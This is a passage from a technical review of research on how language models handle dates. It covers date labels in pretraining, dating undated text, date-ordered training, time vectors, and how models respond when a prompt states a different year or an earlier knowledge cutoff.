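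Responding strongly to dates can also be a problem. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) swapped the collection dates of two versions of a Wikipedia page without changing the text. The share of answers that matched the later version fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models.

### Dating pages that have no date

Most web pages, unlike news articles, have no publication date, and the date they were collected is a poor substitute. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30 to 40 percent of the addresses in its web snapshots were new. The crawler had visited the rest before, and their content may or may not have changed since.

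*TiMoE* (2025) nevertheless uses collection dates. It updates the idea of one model per year by training six models, each on a two-year slice of web text from 2013 to 2024. Collection dates are adequate for this purpose because they reliably give the latest date a page could have been written. Each slice contains some older pages, but none written after the slice ended.

The alternative is to estimate the date from the text. This reverses the task of Dhingra and colleagues, since the model predicts the year t from the document x. *BiTimeBERT* (Wang, Jatowt and colleagues, 2023) further trained BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words, on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The model learned to predict each article's month of publication and to restore missing words, with extra practice on time expressions such as "last December".

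On articles it hadn't trained on, BiTimeBERT gave the right year 58.7 percent of the time, against 35.0 percent for ordinary BERT. It gave the right month 31.1 percent of the time, against 2.6 percent for ordinary BERT. A version of BERT trained on the same newspaper without the two new tasks reached 38.7 percent for the year and 8.2 percent for the month, so most of the improvement came from the new tasks. BiTimeBERT's average error was 0.8 years.

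The results were much worse on the London *Times* archive from 1785 to 2009. The model found the right year for only 19.0 percent of articles, and its average error was 40 years. That archive covers a far longer period, and its scanned text has many recognition errors. Still, the result suggests that a dating model should train on the same kinds of pages it will have to date.

Developers could run a model like this over undated pages and label each page with its most probable year. At the accuracy BiTimeBERT reached on the newspaper it was trained on, though, about 41 percent of the labels would be wrong, which conflicts with the advice to make training labels as genuine as possible. Developers could label only the pages where the model gives one year a high probability, or use a range of years. The model chooses among the dates in its training data, so a model trained on articles up to 2026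 could not label a page 2036, even if the whole page were about that year. The method would therefore avoid the mistake that most weakens a future label, which is attaching it to pages written before that date.

Wang, Jatowt and Cai (2024) extended BiTimeBERT with a training task about people's names, because most people are in the news for a limited time. A mention of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually points to 2022 or later, while a mention of Paris fits almost any year. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) combines several models that each specialize in one period. Together they date documents better than a single model trained on the whole range.

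One model can also learn both to predict text from a date and to infer a date from text. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, TempoBERT, which adds the date to the text and sometimes hides it during training, so that the model has to infer it from the words. This resembles the proposal to place date blocks both before and after a passage. TempoBERT was slightly worse at dating sentences than an ordinary BERT trained for that task. With CTRL, users can infer a passage's label by computing the passage's probability under each possible label and seeing which is highest, so no labels need to be hidden during training.

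### Labels on larger training sets

Since 2025, researchers have labelled much larger amounts of training text, mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name before each page for the first 90 percent of training. They left the labels out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a model trained without labels on 240 billion. Its perplexity was no better than that of a model trained without labels on the same 160 billion tokens, so measuring perplexity alone can fail to show some effects of labels.

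Two of Gao and colleagues' results bear on future dates. Putting the invented address "factquizmaster.com" before a prompt improved the model's answers to common-knowledge questions, so a website name can work even if it never occurred in training. This is encouraging for a label like "2036", which is also new to the model. However, Gao and colleagues also replaced the website names with meaningless codes, and concluded that the main role of a label is to group documents from the same source. No training documents come from after the cutoff, so a label like "2036" has none to group. The model would have to rely on the label's meaning, as it presumably did with "fact" and "quiz", and "2036" means only that the year is ten years after 2026.

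The effect on training speed also depends on how detailed the label is. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested web addresses, topics and scores for educational quality as labels on 1.5-billion-parameter models. With full addresses or finely graded quality scores in front of the text, the models needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Coarse labels, such as three levels of quality, gave no such speed-up. The paper did not test dates, but a year is a coarse label, so it might not make training faster. It could still be useful for controlling the output.

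Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label after the text and training the model to predict it. This gave a smaller speed-up, but it would let users get a model's estimate of a text's date. When the label came first, both research teams excluded its tokens from the training objective, so those models were not trained to predict labels.

Labels can also harm performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) examined models trained on artificial languages with known rules and found that labels made them worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage. This supports the worry that a model that is always given the date will not learn to infer it. A newspaper header typed as ordinary text is a very short passage, so a model that depends on labels may be particularly bad at interpreting it.

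The closest recent parallel is *MAPLE* (2026), which labels text with places instead of dates. The start of the school year depends on the country, just as Ronaldo's team depends on the year. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained models from scratch on news labelled with its web address, country and continent. They then asked each model the same question with two different country labels and counted how often its preference moved towards the right answer for both countries.

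Mukherjee and colleagues also named the country in prompts to models trained without labels, which separates the effect of labels in training from the effect of the information in the prompt. At 3 billion parameters, the unlabelled model succeeded on 21.4 percent of the pairs and the labelled model on 24.1 percent, so labels in training helped, but the unlabelled model could already do most of this from a prompt. If dates work the same way, the sceptics who expect date labels to add little to the clues in ordinary text are largely right about past years, though not necessarily about future ones. A similar experiment with dates would be easy to set up, because the articles they used also had publication years, which they left out of the labels.

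Labelling training documents is practical for commercial-scale models too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose developers put labels for content type, language, subject area and source before each training document. It does not mention a date label.

### Whole pages under a future date

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that adds dates to a large pretraining set and then has the model write freely under later dates. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) call for models that explicitly represent when a text originated, and say their preliminary experiments show how difficult this is.

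Dhingra and colleagues isolated the effect of the label well, because they gave the labelled and unlabelled models the same articles and the same amount of training. But their test was to fill a gap in a sentence, which is much easier than writing a page. In one of their 2020 examples, somebody accuses Liverpool of "crossing the line" during a win over his Chelsea side, and the model has to supply the name Frank Lampard. The sentence comes from 2020 and already contains most of the news. A model given only a header has to invent the match, the quarrel and the manager, and an early mistake can affect the rest of the page.

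A direct test would compare two models trained on the same text up to the end of 2022, one with date labels and one without. Both would write thousands of front pages for days in 2024, with the date in each prompt. Researchers could count how often the pages report particular election results or prices and compare those frequencies with what happened. They could also repeat the test with the date changed to 2022 or 2030. If the pages stayed much the same, the model would not be using the date, even if its writing looked realistic.

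## Experiments on order, trends and elapsed time

A date label links a text to its year. To predict a year with no text yet, a model must also learn how text changes from year to year. For example, the word "pretrain" became much more common in papers on language processing after 2018. A model that has learned only what each year's papers look like may generate 2020 papers that look like those from 2019. If it has also learned the trend, it should predict that the word will keep spreading.

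### Predicting next year's abstracts

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, built models meant to use such trends. They sort documents by year and define the task as estimating

P(next word | earlier words of the document, all documents from earlier years)

They started from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 gives every word in its vocabulary a score that depends on the preceding text, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Li and Flanigan added a bias to each score:

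P(w) = exp(s_w + B_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v + B_v)

Here s_w is GPT-2's score for the word w, B_w is that word's bias for the year, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. A bias of 1.1, for instance, triples a word's odds against any word with a bias of zero. The researchers computed the bias in three ways:

- The word-frequency model takes the number of times a word occurred in each of the preceding years. A small network that processes a sequence one step at a time turns these counts into a bias for the coming year.
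- The contextual model replaces the counts with vectors that summarize how papers used the word in each year.
- The doubly contextual model also takes account of the abstract written so far, and strengthens or weakens the bias at each position.

Li and Flanigan trained their models on 37,816 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from 2003 to 2019, chose settings using abstracts from 2020, and tested on 5,529 abstracts from 2021. For comparison, they trained ordinary GPT-2 models on either all the earlier years or only the most recent ones. Besides perplexity, they computed a "content perplexity" that leaves out common words such as "the", because research trends show up mostly in words like "neural".

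| Model | Perplexity, 2021 | Content perplexity, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2, all years | 22.76 | 102.03 |
| Ordinary GPT-2, last three years | 21.06 | 92.06 |
| Bias from last year's word counts only | 21.23 | 88.38 |
| Word-frequency model | 20.20 | 87.68 |
| Contextual model | 23.21 | 102.11 |
| Doubly contextual model | 19.81 | 82.43 |

The doubly contextual model gave the correct tokens about 6 percent more probability on average than the best ordinary model did, and the correct content words about 12 percent more. Lookahead leakage probably doesn't explain the gain, since the model's pretrained networks date from 2019.

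It is less clear how much of the gain comes from trends. A bias based on last year's counts alone lowered content perplexity from 92.06 to 88.38, and adding the earlier years lowered it only to 87.68. So for simple word counts, most of the benefit came from knowing how common each word was the year before. The doubly contextual model improved much more, and some of that improvement may reflect real trends. Li and Flanigan don't report a run with the years scrambled, which would have shown how much of the improvement depends on the direction of change.

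The contextual model did worse than all the ordinary models because its bias is the same at every point in an abstract. If "summarization" is becoming popular, the bias makes the word more likely even in an abstract about something else. One sample opens with a European project on information extraction, moves to a special focus on summarizing several documents at once, and ends with deep learning. Each was a plausible subject for a paper, but they don't belong in the same abstract. The doubly contextual model can apply a strong bias where an abstract introduces its method and a weak one where it should repeat an earlier term. A simulated newspaper would need something similar to keep the fashionable words of 2036 out of unrelated articles, such as obituaries.

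Researchers in the field also rated abstracts from each model without knowing which model had written them. They judged the topic new in 33 percent of the doubly contextual model's abstracts, compared with 8 percent for GPT-2 trained on all years and none for GPT-2 trained on the last three years. For new methods, the figures were 50, 25 and 12 percent. For new problems, the figure was 17 percent for all three models. Li and Flanigan say they evaluated 100 abstracts per model, but every score for the all-years, word-frequency and doubly contextual models is a multiple of one twelfth, so the percentages may be based on far fewer abstracts.

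The standard for "new" was also weak, since an abstract only had to match recent research. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that the model can't produce a topic that was absent from its training data. A published sample from the doubly contextual model proposes clustering word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. That idea was more typical of 2015 than of 2021, when most of the field had moved on to large pretrained models. The method can make a known word more common, but it can't supply the name of a product that doesn't exist yet. It also predicts only a short way ahead, since the formula lets the model use abstracts from 2020 to predict those of 2021.

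### Training in date order

Training on documents in date order might teach a model about change without a special component. Most experiments with this method have instead aimed to keep models up to date cheaply.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024, adding one month at a time. Models that trained only on the newest month became much worse at predicting pages from the older crawls. Replay, which mixes text from earlier months into each new round of training, remedied this. Combined with a suitable learning-rate schedule, replay nearly matched the perplexity of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation. On fast-changing subjects, such as the programming library PyTorch, replay could make the results worse.

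Forgetting also hurts forecasting, since a model that has forgotten what it learned about the 2010s has fewer examples of how often governments fall or companies fail. Replaying older documents can reduce forgetting, but it weakens the original reason for using date order, because the next document may be ten years older than the last one instead of slightly newer.

Fabre and colleagues tested date order on larger models, with 6 billion parameters. They trained one model on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in order and another on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024, using 2.5 trillion tokens for each. The two models did about equally well on general language tests. The researchers also asked more than 7,000 questions about facts that change, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and scored almost at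 chance on those about 2024. The researchers had saved a copy of the ordered model after each year of crawls, and every copy was most accurate on the year just before its training text ended.

This comparison is not entirely fair to shuffling, because the final ordered model had trained on pages from 2025, many of which also mention the events of 2024. The version saved at the end of the 2021 crawls had trained on four years of steadily newer pages, yet its accuracy still declined for later years, as did that of every other saved version after its own cutoff. Date order moved the year with the highest accuracy closer to the cutoff but not past it. Many of these answers were unpredictable, so some decline was inevitable, and a test of foresight would have to check whether the model became suitably less confident.

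### When the year stops being useful

Date labels and date order can work against each other. Zhao and Zhu showed this with invented biographies of 25,000 people, covering 2000 to 2024. A typical record begins "In 2010" and gives the person's birthday, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Birthdays never change, degrees change a few times and jobs change more often. Zhao and Zhu trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on the same records, either shuffled or with each person's records in date order.

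When the training records were in date order, knowing the year hardly improved the best possible prediction, because neighbouring records mostly agreed. A model can therefore do well in training while almost ignoring the year label. When Zhao and Zhu asked about a particular year, the model trained in date order answered well only if it had just trained on that period. It went through the full 25 years five times, and on each pass it forgot each period as it learned the next. The model trained on shuffled records answered well for all the years tested.

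The ordered models needed 27 to 58 percent fewer training steps than the shuffled ones to learn a corrected fact or a fact about a new person. The largest model trained with dates learned a correction in 54 steps, compared with 87.5 for its shuffled counterpart. Zhao and Zhu attribute most of this advantage to larger initial gradients, so each training step moves the model further toward the new fact.

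They also tried a compromise, shuffling the older records and keeping only those from 2021 to 2024 in date order. This model was accurate about both past years and the present, and it took 16 to 44 percent fewer steps to update than a fully shuffled one. Developers who want a model to respond to the label "2036" might use a similar mixture, since shuffled history encourages the model to use labels. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would use a future label well, because none of the questions were about years after 2024.

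### Adding and subtracting years

Researchers can also look for change in the model itself. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained copies of T5 further on text from a single year or month. They then subtracted the original model's weights, which are its internal numbers, from the weights of each copy:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

The result, τ_t, is a "time vector" for the period t. Adding it to the original weights θ_pre gives the model for that period. Vectors for neighbouring years were more alike than vectors for distant ones, which suggests a model for a missing year might lie between its neighbours.

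Averaging worked modestly well for news. The researchers averaged the vectors for 2012 and 2016 and tested the result on 2013 to 2015. The perplexity was 13.77, compared with 13.92 for the 2012 model, 13.84 for the 2016 model and 13.65 for models trained on the right year. Averaging closed over a third of the gap between the 2016 model and the models trained on the right year. But averaging every year's vector did not produce one model that worked well for all periods. On news, it did worse than the best single-year model and far worse than a model trained on all the years together.

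Predicting 2036 requires going beyond the last known year, which is harder than filling a gap. Nylund and colleagues describe a method for "generalizing to the future", but it relies on text from the target year, so it can't be used for a year that hasn't happened. To update a news summarizer from 2012 to 2016, they added to it the difference between a model of ordinary 2016 news and a model of ordinary 2012 news. This saves the work of writing new sample summaries.

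*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* includes a small test of real extrapolation in a search model. The researchers took the difference between the vectors for 2021 and 2022 as the direction of time and combined it with the vector for 2018. On questions from December 2023, the resulting model scored 30.00 out of 100 for ranking quality, compared with 27.78 for the 2022 model and 42.45 for a model trained on 2023. Extrapolating about a year ahead therefore closed about 15 percent of the gap between those two models. The model only had to rank existing documents, not write new ones.

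Extending the line by ten years would also magnify its errors. Adding the difference between 2025 and 2026 ten times to reach 2036 would multiply by ten any part of that difference that was specific to 2026, such as a World Cup.

The experiments by Nylund and colleagues show that some change is regular. Each additional year between training and test text raised news perplexity by a fairly constant amount, about 0.5 percent for the largest model and 1.7 percent for the smallest. There was also a seasonal pattern, with a model trained on one December doing relatively well on other Decembers. This pattern helps in simulating a front page dated December 5, 2036, which will probably mention Christmas shopping and the weather, but it doesn't help in predicting the election results.

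### Generating the time of the next message

All these methods tie text to calendar dates. A model can instead learn how much time passes between events and what usually happens after that much time.

Tanzer, Ahdritz and Melas-Kyriazi (2024), in *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts*, trained models to generate the time of the next message along with its contents. Each event in a transcript has a time t, a speaker s and a message m. The model generates them in that order:

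P(t, s, m | past) = P(t | past) × P(s | past, t) × P(m | past, t, s)

This lets the model skip the hours when nobody writes. If it predicts the next message for 8 a.m. tomorrow, the program waits until then and sends it. If the user writes first, the program discards the planned message and the model generates a new one. A forecasting system could work similarly, jumping from one important event to the next and revising its predictions when real news arrives.

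One set of transcripts contained nine years of private messages between two of the researchers, almost 1.4 million messages with times recorded to a tenth of a second. The models were trained on the first 95 percent and tested on the last 2.5 percent. One of the two correspondents rated the models' continuations and the real ones from 0 to 6. The best model trained on the messages, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 3.90 for consistency and 4.40 for how well it imitated the pair, compared with 5.95 and 6.00 for the real continuations. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only a recent excerpt in its prompt, scored higher for consistency (5.30) but much lower for imitation (1.80).

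The other set contained 1,000 hours of US Supreme Court arguments. Llama 2 scored 4.3 for content and 4.8 for timing, while the real transcripts scored 3.7 and 3.9. The rater was not a legal expert, and a computer voice played every transcript one word at a time. The model was rated above the real arguments, so a rater's impression can be a poor measure of realism.

In both cases the rater judged whether a continuation was plausible, not whether it matched what the people said next. The court model also recorded time only within a repeating ten-second cycle, so it could not represent a longer silence. Tanzer and colleagues suggest that the method could be extended to any sequence of events, as a "sparse-over-time" model of the world. The format allows an interval of ten years, but chats contain few examples of such long intervals for a model to learn from.

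### Supplying elapsed seconds outside the prompt

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tested whether a model can use an interval that doesn't appear in its text. For example, a prompt might say that a stored result stays valid for an hour. The model should reuse the result if 30 minutes have passed and fetch a new one if two hours have. The system converts the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers and uses them to adjust the model's internal activity. The researchers kept the original weights of a 3-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones.

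The model had to choose one of four actions. It was right 93 percent of the time with the correct interval, 55 percent with the interval set to zero, and 33 percent with an interval taken from another example. When the interval from the other example called for a different one of the four actions, the model chose that action about 90 percent of the time, so it was clearly using the interval it was given, even when it was wrong.

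However, a model trained with the elapsed time written in the prompt reached 99 percent, so supplying it as ordinary text worked better. The hidden channel also generalized unevenly. Accuracy was 84 percent for new intervals within the training range, but only 51 percent for questions about when a usage quota resets, which had appeared in training only in combination with other conditions.

Each answer in the experiment follows from a fixed rule, so a few lines of ordinary code would get every question right, as Siavoshian and colleagues point out. No such rule determines what a newspaper will print after a given number of seconds. The longest interval in the experiment was a week, and ten years is about 520 times as long.

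### Short steps and long horizons

A model trained to predict over short intervals must reach ten years ahead either in many short steps or in one long one. Hubinger and colleagues raised this problem for date-ordered training.

Suppose a model writes the news one month at a time, and each month's output becomes the starting point for the next. As an invented example, say that each step has a 97 percent chance of staying on a realistic path, independently of the others, and that a simulation which leaves the path never returns. The chance of still being on it after 120 months is

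0.97^120 ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 percent. Small differences in the quality of each step have large effects over ten years:

| Chance that a monthly step stays realistic | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 69% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Telling 99 percent from 99.9 percent would take many test months, so a model that looks excellent one month ahead could still be useless at ten years. Some errors are also too small to make any single step unrealistic. If real prices rise by 0.25 percent a month and simulated prices by 0.20 percent, nobody would notice the difference after a month. After ten years, real prices would have risen by 35 percent and simulated prices by 27 percent.

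The assumption that a simulation never recovers is too pessimistic for some errors. An invented bus strike in 2027 will have little effect on the front page of 2036, and a model that gets one winter's weather wrong can still get the next one right. An invented war, however, would affect everything after it. The assumption of independence may be too optimistic. A model trained on real newspapers has to continue from its own imperfect ones, and an odd page makes the next page more likely to be odd. The model might even continue them as if they were fiction.

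Short steps are not wrong in principle. If A is the state of the world now, B its state next month and C its state the month after, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(B | A) × P(C | B)

provided that B includes everything about A that still matters for C. With perfect one-month predictions, 120 such steps would give a perfect ten-year prediction. But the model passes on text and not the state of the world. Secret negotiations or a slowly failing bridge may be missing from the front page of B and still decide what happens in C. Keeping all the earlier pages in the prompt would help, and at about a thousand tokens each, 120 monthly front pages would fit in a modern model's prompt.

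A single jump avoids this accumulation of errors. In the invented example, a model that goes directly from 2026 to 2036 needs to be realistic only 3 percent of the time to do better than the monthly one. But it has to account for ten years of events without writing them down, so the page may mention a new currency with no plausible history behind it. Going in steps produces that history, and a reader can check where it goes wrong.

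Long jumps are also hard to learn because there are so few examples. The crawls in TiC-LM give 113 pairs of consecutive snapshots but at most 15 pairs ten years apart, because only crawls from May 2013 to July 2014 could be matched with one a decade later. The ten-year pairs would also all cover nearly the same period. Training on intervals of many lengths, each stated in the label, would let a model learn from one-year and three-year jumps as well. Newspaper archives could supply more decades, but a model would then have to learn which changes between 1926 and 1936 help predict the ten years after 2026.

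## Tests of finished models told that it is another year

Most people who want a model to write a front page from 2036 can't retrain it with date labels, so they have to tell a finished model the date. Hubinger and colleagues tried this informally on GPT-3.5, and researchers have since measured the effects of a stated date more precisely. The most direct of these studies, by van Adrichem and colleagues, compares the year that a model gives, when asked, to the year that its grammar implies.

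### The associative and the declarative year

Someone writing in 2026 will continue "In 2019 there" with "was" and "In 2031 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues use this habit to locate a model's present without asking about it. They give the model "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on, and record the probabilities of five possible next words. The associative year is the first year for which

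P(is) + P(are) + P(will) > P(was) + P(were)

The present tense counts with the future because "In 2031 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled".

Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. The Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years on the same models. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model whose training data ended in December 2023, the associative year was 2023. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same cutoff, switched tense at 2022.

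The declarative year is the average answer to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models' answers vary widely between prompts. At the end of pretraining, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After training on instructions and suitable responses, it answered 2023 every time. The researchers then repeated that training without any example containing a number of 1000 or more, which removed all the years. The model now consistently answered 2021, so instruction training made the answers consistent, and the years in the examples influenced which year the model gave.

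A model's statements about its own training cutoff can be badly wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs given by developers and by the models themselves with changes in what the models know. Claude 3 Opus gave its cutoff as 2021, but Anthropic gave August 2023, and the model's knowledge changed noticeably at April and August 2023.

### Stating a different year in the prompt

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2-1B with a system prompt that stated the year, then used the system prompt to tell it that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. The model gave the exact stated year in 94.6 percent of the 351 cases, but its associative year matched the stated year in only 1.7 percent and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

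When the prompt gave the year as 2041, for example, the model answered that it was 2041, but it still switched from the past tense to the present and future tenses at 2024. It would therefore probably write about 2030 as if it were in the future.

The model can answer a question about the current year by copying a number from the prompt, but to choose the right verb tense for 2030, it has to compare 2030 with the stated year and override a tendency from pretraining. That tendency is strong because almost every sentence about 2030 in the training text treats it as the future. In a larger version, OLMo2-7B, the researchers traced the choice of tense to a single direction in the model's internal activity at the year's last token. Swapping in the value from a different year changed the predicted tense. They found no consistent location for the year the model gives when asked what year it is.

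However, the system prompt always said 2023 during training, so the model could learn to repeat the stated year but saw no examples of how a different year should affect its verbs. Labels that varied from document to document throughout pretraining would supply such examples, but this experiment doesn't test them.

The 1.7 percent also comes from one small model. With the current year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, stated every target year correctly, and its associative year matched 53.3 percent of them. The 9-billion-parameter version also stated every year correctly, but its associative year matched only 1.1 percent. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size in either of the two additional model families, and no model changed its verb tenses to fit the year as reliably as the best models stated the year.

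### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two stronger methods. They first trained models on instruction examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount, so a shift of 200 turned 2023 into 2223. They also tried weight editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's internal numbers. One edit aimed at the declarative year and another at the link between years and verb tenses. The table gives the associative year that each method produced.

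| Target year | Year in the prompt | Shifted training examples | Edit of the declarative year | Edit of the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
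| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

Shifted examples moved the declarative year to within a year of every target, but the associative year reached its target in only the 2029 model, one of eight. It came close in the 2041 model and moved a long way in the 2058 model. The associative year overstates how well these two models did, because it records only the first switch from past to future. Over all the years from 1900 to 2250, their tense probabilities fitted the target worse than an even split between past and future would have.

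Editing the associative year brought it within six years of every target but left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. The researchers trained the edit on the correct tense for a large sample of years, using sentence openings such as "During 2030 they", so its success is not very surprising. This training can teach a model to write about 2030 in the past tense without teaching it what happened that year.

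The order of pretraining data had a clearer effect. OLMo2 is pretrained in two stages, and between them the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Simple counts of years and tenses in the two sets of training text moved in the same direction. Changing the pretraining data therefore shifts the year a model associates with the present more reliably than adding a line to the prompt.

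### Verb tense and knowledge of the world

A test of verb tense shows where a model places the boundary between past and future, but not whether it describes the world of the right year. A page dated 2036 could put every verb in the right tense and still name the president of 2026 as the current one. It could also describe a plausible 2036 but use the wrong tenses.

Van Adrichem and colleagues checked whether models' factual answers imply the same current year as their grammar. They asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics. An answer of PyeongChang, for instance, fits a year from 2018 to 2021. The OLMo2 base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4 percent of the prompts and an older one for 81 percent. The rest of their answers were made up. The instruction-trained versions gave the current answer for 25 percent of the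 prompts and declined to answer 54 percent.

In another test, the researchers named an event without its year, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there". The models strongly preferred the past tense even for events after their cutoff. So the neat switch in tense at the cutoff depends on the sentence containing a year, and most sentences in a newspaper article don't.

### When the model knows the later facts

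Real changes to the world allow a more practical test. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on which provinces such places belong to. At least 20 models had learned about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province at least half of the time when the question mentioned the reform.

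When the question gave no date, 14 of those 20 models named the new province alone in at most 11 percent of their answers. Putting a recent date at the start of the question raised this to 100 percent for six models. Putting the date in the system prompt worked much less well. When the system prompt stated today's date and the models answered without first reasoning step by step, 10 of 12 still named only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers to 80 questions that did not mention it. When the models reasoned first and the question said "as of" a date, seven of eight never named only the old province.

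Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may only tell the model when the conversation takes place, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. If so, someone simulating a newspaper should put the date in the newspaper, or in the request for it, and not rely on a system prompt that gives today's date.

A date can also make models change too much in their answers. When the question included a recent date, two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, began assigning places to neighbouring provinces even though the reform had not moved them, and their accuracy on these places fell by about 20 percentage points. A model told that it is 2036 could make the same mistake and change things that will stay the same.

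Phan and Nguyen also cite two related experiments. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) reports mostly small gains from a prefix that gave the date and the model's cutoff. Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an open base model ranked a former office holder above the current one, even though it had learned about both. Adding a one-line date reversed the ranking in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. The benefit of a date therefore varies widely with the model, the type of question and the position of the date.

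In all these tests, the model's training text contained the correct later answer, but getting the model to use it was already difficult. The text has no such answer for December 2036, so the model would have to work out what is likely to have changed.

### Dates that should make no difference

A change in the output does not prove that a model understood the date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) put each date in 2024 in turn in the system prompt and asked nine models the same questions. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date, yet accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between the best and worst dates. On mathematics problems, the largest difference was 14 points.

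Comparing the best and worst of 366 days exaggerates the effect of a typical date change. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) compared pairs of dates from 2024 to 2026. In the median case, 6.6 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong, but these switches largely cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only 2.3 points. Changing the date by a single day switched 4.3 percent of the answers, about as many as changing the number of questions the computer processed at once.

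Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and how late in the year the date was. A date that helped one model was no more likely than any other date to help another model. Rewording the system prompt caused as much variation as changing the date, which suggests that the models were reacting to a small change in the text rather than to its meaning.

The models that Zahran and colleagues tested worded 38 to 81 percent of their answers differently between two nearby dates. This complicates the obvious experiment of comparing a page dated 2026 with one dated 2036. A fair experiment would also sample many pages for December 4 and December 5, 2036. If pages for consecutive days differ as much as pages ten years apart, the differences are weak evidence of what the model predicts will change.

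### Prompts that set an earlier cutoff

Researchers who test forecasting would like to tell a current model that its knowledge ends in, say, 2018, and then ask it about 2020. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such prompts on three kinds of knowledge:

- Facts, such as who the US president was at the stated cutoff. The prompts worked about 82.5 percent of the time.
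- Word meanings, such as "TikTok" as the sound of a clock instead of a video platform. The success rate was about 70 percent.
- Consequences of later events, where it was only about 19.2 percent.

The third kind includes the question of when the Tokyo Olympics took place. A model with a cutoff in 2018 should answer 2020, the scheduled year, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that it affects the answer. Most attempts at this kind of question failed. The models could set aside a later fact when asked about it directly, but their answers to other questions still reflected its effects.

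A counterfactual present has the same defect, because it changes only what the prompt mentions. A realistic page from 2036 would also need to reflect the consequences, such as how ten years of lower birth rates had changed school budgets and house prices.

Models trained to reason before answering did much better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50 percent, compared with about 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 17 percent for GPT-4o, which answer directly. But telling a model to think step by step can lower its accuracy. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that this instruction cut GPT-4o's rate of correct answers about consequences from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. They suspect that the model recalled later events while reasoning and then used them. For gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons by default,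 the instruction made almost no difference.

Asai and colleagues got better results by having the model first restate its cutoff in a short sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its year. Even then, only 66.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers were correct.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers choose and score the questions. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer to questions about consequences in 14.4 percent of cases in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* and in 56.7 percent in the later study. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. They also tested whether a model would deny that an event had happened when it came after the stated cutoff. The best prompts raised success on this test from 72.0 to 89.5 percent, but the correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that made the model more reluctant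 to confirm anything would also have improved the score.

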